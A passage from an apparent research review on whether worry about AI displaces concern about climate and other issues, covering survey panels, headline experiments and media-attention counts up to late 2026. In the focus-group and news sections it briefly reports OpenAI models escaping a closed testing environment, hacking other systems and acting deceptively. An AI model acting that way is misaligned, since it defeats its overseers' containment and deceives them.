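The environment's fall in priority also varied between groups. It was large among people who had felt secure before the pandemic and then became afraid that they could not pay their bills. But people who were unemployed both before and during the pandemic gave the environment higher priority than before, although they also had plenty to worry about. A limited capacity for worry therefore doesn't fully explain the fall. Beiser-McGrath suggests that people turned to the economy to protect what they feared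 losing.

The Belgian study found a similar division among 634 parents surveyed in September 2019 and again from June 2020. Their environmental attitudes hardly changed on average, from 0.737 to 0.731 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, those who strongly agreed that Belgium should postpone green measures to save the economy became less favourable to the environment, by about 0.05, while those who strongly disagreed became slightly more favourable. Fear for the economy might have displaced some of the first group's concern for the environment. But parents answered the question about postponing green measures only in 2020, so those who had already become less favourable to the environment may simply have been more willing to postpone them.

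The clearest sign that worry itself fell comes from Norway. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,998 people from January 2020, just before the virus reached the country, to January 2021. Worry about climate change fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Among all respondents in each year, including people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

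Something other than worry about the virus probably lowered climate worry in Norway. If worry about the virus had caused the fall, the people most worried about infection should have lost the most worry about the climate, but Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship among the 2,065 respondents who answered both sets of questions. People born since 1980 also showed no significant fall, although they worried about the virus about as much as most older groups did. Fear of infection is only one effect of a pandemic, though, and a question about lost income or loneliness might have given a different result.

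### Does alarm spread?

Affect generalisation predicts that the pandemic would make people more worried about the climate. *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. People may attribute their fear to the wrong threat, or one threat may remind them of another that they associate with it.

Surveys often find that people who worry about one threat also worry about others, but this doesn't show that worry about one threat spreads to another. Suppose one person always rates their worry about both COVID-19 and climate change at 2 out of 5, and another always rates both at 4. The two worries are perfectly correlated because the second person is more anxious, not because either worry has affected the other. Under affect generalisation, a rise in a person's worry about COVID-19 from 2 to 4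 should cause their worry about climate change to rise too.

The American survey by Sisco and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. After allowing for party, ideology and other characteristics, people who scored one point higher on worry about COVID-19 scored 0.49 points higher on worry about climate change. The figure was 0.17 for the economy, 0.07 for immigration and 0.01 for illegal immigration, the last indistinguishable from zero. If the link arose because some people worry about everything, it should have been similar for all four.

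Politics might have distorted this comparison. Anxious people may worry more about illegal immigration, while people on the left, who tended to worry more about the climate, may worry less about immigration. If the statistical controls for party and ideology were imperfect, these two effects could have cancelled out and hidden a general tendency to worry. Sisco and colleagues also found that people saw some resemblance between COVID-19 and climate change, but this did not fully explain why the two worries went together.

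Surveying the same people more than once gives better evidence. In the 2020 version of the study, people whose worry about COVID-19 increased tended to report higher worry about climate change. A habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain this, but another event in a person's life, such as losing a job, could have raised both worries.

In Norway, people who worried more about infection also worried slightly more about the climate in January 2021, but their climate worry had not changed differently from other people's over the year. This fits with some people being more anxious in general, rather than worry about one threat increasing worry about another. Sisco and colleagues concluded in 2020 that "worry begets worry", which is too strong given the Norwegian result and the tiny rise in climate worry in the six cities they studied. There is better evidence that COVID-19 displaced little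 climate worry than that it increased it.

Evidence from Japan's 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident points the other way. Nakayachi and colleagues studied the public's response, and as Gregersen and colleagues describe the results, anxiety rose about hazards such as a nuclear accident but fell about global warming and even chemical food additives. People who had just seen a disaster may have rated other hazards lower because those hazards seemed mild by comparison, without having run out of worry.

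### Could the surveys have missed displacement?

*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) presents the most direct challenge. It analysed the wording of nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. During surges of COVID-19, these tweets expressed less fear, anxiety and other negative emotion. The pattern held after accounting for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and political events. It was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

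The share of climate tweets that express fear can fall even if nobody becomes less afraid of climate change. Suppose 100 people each post one tweet about the climate, 60 of them in fearful language. If a surge leads 30 of the fearful ones to tweet about the virus instead, 30 of the remaining 70 climate tweets are fearful, and the share falls from 60% to 43%. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow individual accounts or ask the people who stopped tweeting about the climate how they felt.

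Critics can also object that the surveys covered too short a time, since Sisco and colleagues' city data end in August 2020 and worry might take longer to fade than attention. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2020), argues that people see less risk in a threat when they are too distracted to notice it. If so, a long loss of attention would eventually reduce worry too.

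Later surveys give little sign of this. Gregersen and colleagues cite polls from the second half of 2021 in which climate worry reached record levels in several countries, including Norway. Bruegel (2025), an economic research institute in Brussels, compared answers from nearly 8,000 people in five European Union countries in 2024 with answers from 2020. Europeans still worried about climate change, although the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had made them feel much less secure. However, the comparison starts in 2020, so it could miss a fall early in the pandemic.

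A survey can also come too late to detect displacement. If the effect lasts only a few weeks, as the tweets might suggest, people could lose and regain their worry about climate change between interviews a year apart. This criticism applies to the Norwegian panel, whose second survey came ten months after the virus arrived. It applies less to Evensen and colleagues, who questioned people during lockdown, and hardly at all to the daily data from the six cities.

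Ceiling effects could also hide changes in worry. Someone who already answers "extremely worried" can't choose a higher answer if their worry rises, and may give the same answer after it falls if it had been far above what that answer requires. But the average Norwegian was near the middle of the scale, with room to move either way, and the Belgian researchers checked that attitudes had ample room to fall. On open questions about the most important issue, so few people name climate change that most respondents' answers can't show a fall in concern. In the British Election Study, nobody in the sample who was unemployed before the pandemic had named it.

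The most serious objection to Evensen and colleagues' study is that it measured beliefs rather than worry. A person can keep believing that climate change is serious, out of habit or political loyalty, while worrying much less about it. Evensen and colleagues accept this and call for measures based more on emotion. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the finite pool of worry. The studies in Norway and the six cities measured worry directly and still found only small changes, so the case against large displacement doesn't depend on the British panel.

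A defender of the hypothesis can reply that Norwegians were not very worried about catching the virus, so they may never have reached the limit of how much they could worry. Testing this requires a crisis that keeps people afraid in their daily lives.

### War and living costs

*Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys of the European Union's 27 countries from January 2022, just before the invasion, and the autumn of that year. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries and stayed the same in the other eight. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, possibly because the war displaced some concern about the climate. But Europe also had an exceptionally hot summer between the two surveys, which may have raised climate fear enough to hide a larger effect of the war.

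Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine, conducted in September and October 2023. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and just over half chose 10, meaning their lives had changed completely. Of these people, 56% were highly worried about experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44% of those who rated the war's effect at 5 or below. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the worst-affected group.

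If war used up people's capacity to worry, the worst-affected group should have been the least worried about the weather. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek have no data from before the invasion, so they can't show that the war raised anyone's climate worry. The difference was also clear only among people who gave the war the maximum score. Some of them may tend to pick the top of any scale, including "very worried" about the weather. Others may have been thinking of environmental damage from the war, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. The survey is still good evidence that people can fear a war and the climate at once.

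In April 2022, Rinscheid and Koos asked 5,438 people in Germany to imagine the coming autumn. They randomly assigned each person one of four scenarios: a worse war with steep price rises, a severe new wave of COVID-19 with restrictions on freedom, both crises, or neither. Participants then rated their willingness to pay more, or give up some freedom, to limit climate change. The war scenario made no significant difference. The COVID-19 scenario increased willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedom by 0.15 points, both on seven-point scales.

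Random assignment solves the problem of other events happening at the same time, but imagining high bills is milder than paying them. *Energy cost concerns as driver of carbon pricing opposition* used German survey data on the energy crisis that followed the invasion. People who had suffered hardship from energy costs were significantly less likely to support carbon pricing, which makes fossil fuels more expensive. This needn't mean that they worried less about the climate, because someone who is struggling to heat their home has a good reason to oppose a higher heating bill.

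Climate change's rank among public concerns has moved more than people's ratings of how much it worries them. Collins (2025), in *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*, reports an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, in which 52% named war among their top three concerns and 31% named climate change. In countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in 2022, the gap between climate change and the leading concern had grown from 12 to 16 points. Climate change could fall in such a ranking without anyone worrying less about it. Clean Energy Wire's *Ukraine war overtakes climate change as young Germans' main concern* reports that war became the top concern among Germans aged 14 to 29, while the share worried about climate change stayed almost the same, at more than half.

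### From climate change to AI

None of these studies measured worry about AI. How well their findings apply to AI depends on whether it is the new threat, as the other crises were, or the existing one, as climate change was.

The pandemic killed millions of people and confined many more to their homes, yet average worry about climate change in Norway fell by only about a tenth of a point. News about AI has so far disrupted daily life much less, so it is unlikely to displace much worry about the climate. It could still take space and time from climate change, as the pandemic did, without making people feel the climate is any safer.

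The effect of a war or a recession on worry about AI is harder to predict. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, because attitudes become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. Most people have had much less time to form views about losing control of AI. Worry about AI may therefore resemble worry about climate change in 2008 more than in 2020, and the recession studies found larger falls in concern than most of the pandemic studies. However, the recession studies mostly compared places or different samples of people, so their methods may explain some of the difference.

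Party loyalty may also have kept climate attitudes steady. Whether a party treats climate change as urgent or exaggerated, its voters hear the same message before and after a crisis. AI is not yet tied to either American party, so opinion about it could move quickly if party leaders took opposing sides. If this happened during a recession, researchers could again mistake the effect of party cues for displacement.

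The kind of crisis would also matter. COVID-19 drew attention to jobs and the economy because people could see the connection, and a recession that voters blamed on automation could similarly draw attention to AI. They would probably focus more on lost work than on alignment, since someone who has just lost a job to an AI system has little immediate reason to ask whether its developers could control a more capable one.

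## Message experiments: whether one warning about AI weakens another

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to one randomly chosen group but not another, then comparing their answers. This is harder to do with a pandemic, which changes people's incomes, routines and news all at once. Most such experiments on AI compare different AI warnings, because critics have argued since 2023 that talk of human extinction draws concern away from harms AI already causes.

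### The distraction argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public, the press and legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up much of the attention that AI receives.
3. Problems that receive less attention also receive less money and weaker laws.
4. Talk of extinction therefore leads people to neglect bias, job loss, misinformation and other present harms.

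The conclusion follows only if total attention to AI is fixed. If extinction stories draw readers away from sport and celebrity news, attention to AI grows, and AI's present harms need not get less attention.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other examples. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called extinction talk a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, said it distracts from things that matter now. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted more attention on current problems, so critics of technology companies are not the only people who make this argument.

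The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that constant focus on such scenarios had made AI's real harms worse. Ball (2026) made the same complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The business professor Ethan Mollick took a milder view in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He thought people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but feared they would then be unable to talk about anything else, including policies to protect jobs.

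Some people in AI safety make the reverse complaint. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement that took up everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction risk. Concerns about data centres and child safety draw crowds, and Leicht fears they would also dominate the legislation.

### Three experiments with headlines

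*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether extinction warnings make people less concerned about present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

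Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

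Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. *Likelihood* was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. A dash means the article gives no result.

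| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

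Asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 had been false, about three would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently took in what they read. On most measures, their concern about present harms did not fall. In the third experiment, people rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for capability and likelihood, even after reading about existential threats. They rated the two kinds of risk about equally for impact.

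The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). People who had read about existential threats seemed to think that bias or job loss would matter less if it happened. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was +0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small drop but not one of 0.42.

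The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second sample was British, and participants in that sample rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, while those in the third experiment rated them all. Either difference might explain the gap. The simple average of the two estimates is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so if extinction headlines do make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

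The article's title claims more than these measures support, because distraction is a loss of attention, while the measures of capability, likelihood and impact capture only judged likelihood or severity. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, announced the results under the headline *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, although none of the three measures recorded how alarmed participants felt. In the same announcement, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

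### From five headlines to months of news

Because participants were randomly assigned, any differences between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the headlines. But the control group read nothing about AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI at all.

The survey also removed the competition that the distraction argument depends on. On a news site, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, and many readers will never see the second story. In the experiment, everyone then answered questions about immediate risks, which directed their attention to those harms. The results show that people do not dismiss present harms when asked about them, but not whether they would think of those harms unprompted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly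 counts the experiments as evidence against distraction within individuals, but not among the institutions that set agendas, fund research and regulate AI.

Months of coverage could have larger or different effects than five headlines. A single exposure often changes little. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with American parents, personalised letters about climate change increased empathy but did not make the problem feel more certain or more personal. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which randomly chosen Americans were told that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the nearest date barely changed how much they worried about losing work.

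The effects of a message also fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced doubts about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month. In the other, the effect disappeared within two weeks.

But news coverage is repeated, so small effects can build up faster than they fade. Suppose one week of extinction stories lowers a person's rating of present harms by 0.1 points. If 36% of an effect survives four weeks, about 77% survives each week. With the same coverage every week, the total fall levels off at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.4 points, which is four times the effect of a single week but still modest on a ten-point scale. The calculation assumes that every week's stories have the same effect, but readers might get bored or start to resist the message.

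Hoes and Gilardi did not question participants again weeks later. To measure whether effects build up, researchers would have to vary what people read over several months and record both how they rated each risk and which stories they chose for themselves.

### Which warnings people find compelling

People can stay concerned about present harms after an extinction warning, even if the warning persuades few of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

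The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message scored around zero if people chose it as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The theme was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

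Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the greatest potential to mobilise people. But they measured that potential by asking which messages people found compelling, and did not ask anyone to sign a petition or contact a politician. Their focus groups also give reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

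The method also measures only relative appeal. A respondent who would rate three messages about jobs and children 8 out of 10 and an extinction message 7 will always choose the extinction message as least compelling, despite finding it persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also drastically lower the average. For example, a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

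Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak result on extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The survey did not test these explanations separately. Avoiding reminders of death is unlikely to be the whole reason, because weapons of mass destruction also threaten mass death and scored higher.

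Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation and one for Blue State, which both run public campaigns. The fourth worked for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find messages that would build support for regulating AI, which gave them a reason to identify the best message correctly. But the paper also argues at length against extinction messages before it presents the test.

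Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring action by recording signatures on real Change.org petitions as well as opinions. Their experiment on narratives about AI and jobs included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on work and substantial demand for government action. A similar experiment could offer one group a petition about jobs and another a petition about extinction, and count the signatures.

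Extinction arguments may also need more than a sentence or two to change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed objections with a moderator for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people surveyed both before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject.

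The event had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was also one of the survey's two authors. Some people may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. The survey did not ask about present harms, so it cannot show whether the newly alarmed listeners cared less about them.

### How worries about AI might reinforce each other

Swoboda and colleagues argue that discussion of existential risk can increase attention to other AI risks. This could happen in several ways. The same companies build the systems behind both kinds of harm, so distrust over one may extend to the other. A person who has seen a chatbot deceive someone may find it easier to imagine a more powerful system deceiving its developers. People who become interested in AI through stories about extinction may also go on to learn about its effects on work. This would be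 affect generalisation within a single subject, where the threats resemble each other more than a pandemic resembles climate change.

Hoes and Gilardi's results offer modest support. Six of their seven estimates for immediate risks are above zero, but only one of those six is significant after the correction, and several come from the same respondents.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest this more strongly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In both rounds, the script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. In July, it then used warnings from the heads of AI companies to support its case for catastrophic risk, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

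In August, the script replaced those warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. This suggests that a real example of lost control led conservatives to take catastrophic risks seriously when warnings about present harms alone had not.

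Engagious, a message-testing firm, did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It also made other changes between rounds, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Those changes, or differences between the groups, might therefore explain the improvement. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may want AI regulated for different reasons.

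Fortune (2026) similarly argues that Coxon's warning spread in September because many Americans were already angry about data centres, whereas there was no such backlash to build on when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning in May 2023. This is plausible, but AI also became far more capable in those three years, which would have made any warning easier to believe. Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI, doubts that the data-centre backlash will do much for safety by itself, though it may be a chance to get more people to think seriously about AI.

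Worry about AI can overlap with worry about the environment. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, a larger share than said the same of meat production or air travel. For these people, a story about a data centre's heavy electricity use may increase both worries.

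### Money and laws

Even if individuals can worry about both kinds of harm, funders and legislators may have to choose between them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers have limited time. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. That sum shows that fear of advanced AI attracts money. Whether it took money from work on AI's present harms depends on what the funder would otherwise have supported, which might have been malaria prevention or pandemic preparedness.

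Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of neglect. They note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as more distant dangers. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Critics had also said that talk of extinction drove investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the team was not wholly neutral.

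They rely partly on a 2023 study, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which Grunewald looked for signs that the surge of interest in extinction had harmed work on present problems. Grunewald found that policymakers were still addressing current harms, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. The British government's AI Safety Summit that year did emphasise existential risk, but an international meeting might reasonably concentrate on global dangers.

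These trends rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but they can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. If searches for AI ethics rose by 20% but would have risen by 40% without the warnings, the warnings would have displaced some interest. The study also covers only the first months after the surge, and funders can take years to change their priorities.

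Some policies conflict however much attention each problem gets. Richards and colleagues observe that limits on publishing AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. A legislator who cares equally about both dangers would still have to choose between such measures.

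### AI against climate change and pandemics

Richards and colleagues also claim more broadly that treating extinction from AI as a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They compare the risk from AI with asteroid strikes, which could also end humanity but receive little money because they are so unlikely. The comparison depends on their view that a rogue AI is extremely unlikely too. Someone who thinks the danger is substantial could agree that attention is limited and conclude that AI should get more of it.

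No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about AI lowers concern about climate change or pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first experiment how important other societal issues were, but their article assesses only whether some effects of AI distract from others. Rinscheid and Koos's German experiment on support for climate action used imagined war and COVID-19 scenarios, not warnings about AI.

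A direct test would randomly assign people to read a warning about AI, a warning about climate change or an article on an unrelated subject. Researchers would measure how much each person worried about each threat, which news stories they chose to open and how they ranked the two threats as priorities for government action. The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts that one worry will displace another most among people who already worry a lot, so researchers would also compare those people with everyone else.

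Such an experiment would have to be large to detect a change as small as the one in Norwegians' climate worry, which fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale during the pandemic. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small (16 × 1² ÷ 0.1²). To detect whether the effect differs by 0.1 points between very worried people and everyone else, they would need about four times as many people, even if half the sample were very worried.

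## News and search records: AI's rise and its link with climate concern

Experiments can show how five headlines change people's answers, but not how often people see such headlines or whether those headlines replace climate stories. To find out, researchers count news articles, internet searches and social-media posts. These counts measure attention rather than worry, and all three are easy to misread.

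### How researchers count attention

Researchers usually measure news coverage by searching an archive for a word or phrase. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets through Media Cloud, an open-source archive. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10% of stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change.

This does not mean that AI's dangers got five times as much coverage as climate change, because many AI stories are about products, profits or investment. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news after ChatGPT, found that most articles about AI made no central argument about risk. One article urged Sweden to invest in data to avoid falling behind other countries. Even stories about AI's harms mostly cover harms other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential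 risk in 6.7% of North American articles about AI's negative effects and 9.0% of European ones. Risks to society appeared in 50.9% of the North American articles.

Those shares give a rough upper limit on coverage of AI's existential risk. If every AI story in Simon's archive had been about harm, and 9% of them had discussed existential risk, that 9% would have made up 0.9% of all news (10% × 9%). This is less than half of climate change's share, and the true figure was probably far lower.

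Business news can also inflate counts of risk coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) collected 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, 7,983 of them from American outlets. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* published about a quarter of the American articles. A rise in such a count may therefore reflect the interests of investors and managers more than public alarm.

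Word choice can also distort measures of news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to detect language about danger, and found it in 37.7% of AI articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% afterwards. But the software responds to words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", and only about 48% of the passages it classed as risky situations tied the risk to AI. A search for "AI" would also have missed 209 articles in the sample that mentioned ChatGPT but never AI. This problem gets worse over several years as writers adopt new terms such as "p(doom)", AI researchers' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe.

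Google Trends, the usual source for search volumes, publishes an index rather than the number of searches. Canback (2026) notes in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* that this index shows only relative positions. The busiest point in the chosen period scores 100, and Google scales every other point relative to it. Suppose searches for "AI risk" peaked at 1,000 a day in May 2023 and then reached 5,000 a day in September 2026. A chart that ended in 2023 would show the first peak as 100, but one that ran through September 2026 would show it as 20.

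The index can also jump for no obvious reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* reports that searches for both phrases rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. Because public interest rarely falls overnight, automated searches or a change in Google's counting seem more likely than another suggested cause, a European Commission consultation that opened on 6 June.

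Social-media platforms report views, which can exceed the number of readers because one account can produce several views and many viewers will have scrolled past. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, first gives Jacob Coxon's resignation post more than 100 million views and later describes them as "over 100 million accounts".

### From ChatGPT to September 2026

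No published count seems to track coverage of AI risk from 2022 through 2026, so the record has to come from several partial sources.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Early coverage mixed wonder with alarm. The journalism magazine CJR collected headlines, including one about whether ChatGPT could write a reporter's book and feed her kids, and another about a warning that AI might kill humans. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In May, AI scientists and company heads signed the statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

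Talk of extinction then seems to have faded. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a year-end review by a critic of such talk, describes an AI panic that peaked and then fell. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) assumed the decline and suggested that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Both are impressions rather than counts. Lichtenberg's figures for resignation posts also suggest a decline. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. But Leike was better known, and two posts are too few to show a trend.

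One way of talking about AI became less common, but overall coverage of AI did not collapse, since AI still appeared in about a tenth of Simon's stories.

AI risk returned to the news in the summer of 2026. In July, after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon's post followed in September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, added to the panic by putting the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an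 international treaty.

Researchers had been publishing similar odds for years, so novelty does not explain the claim's reach. Anger over data centers may have made people receptive, and Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right, and it may exaggerate how many people had come to agree.

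The alarm continued after that week. In October, the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described loss of control as "emerging as a more pressing concern". But the press may not have helped its readers judge the danger. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained that coverage of the debate had left people without enough answers.

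### Does the record follow Downs's cycle?

Downs's issue-attention cycle fits the first three years fairly well. Before ChatGPT, mainly specialists were alarmed. The 2023 letters resemble the stage of alarmed discovery. Interest then faded as people found AI useful, much as Downs expected for problems whose causes also benefit the public. Talk of extinction declined while AI was becoming more capable, which supports Downs's view that attention does not simply follow real conditions.

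The mood of 2023 fits Downs's account less well, because the people who signed the March letter wanted a pause and had none of the euphoric confidence he described.

The events of 2026 fit Downs's stages even less well. In his last stage, interest revives occasionally, at a lower level, but Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, and the political response was faster and broader than any Lichtenberg found after earlier warnings. Axios points to a year of leaps in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its use in AI research, so attention may have risen this time partly because the danger had increased.

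Hilgartner and Bosk's public arenas model describes 2026 better than Downs's cycle does, because the story gained new drama when the warning came from inside a leading company and a senior colleague there endorsed it. A defender of Downs could call 2026 the start of a second cycle, but if every rise in attention may start a new cycle, no record could count against the theory. The coming months could help separate the two accounts. Downs will look stronger if AI companies keep producing striking incidents and interest fades anyway, with no rival crisis.

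### The PHP flaws and the November outages

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws public and political attention to a problem. Two events in the autumn of 2026 might qualify.

The first concerned PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Tredger's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (2026) reports that researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until they used AI models. The alarm soon spread beyond specialists, and CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) explained the danger to ordinary internet users. By early December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency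 or mass hysteria.

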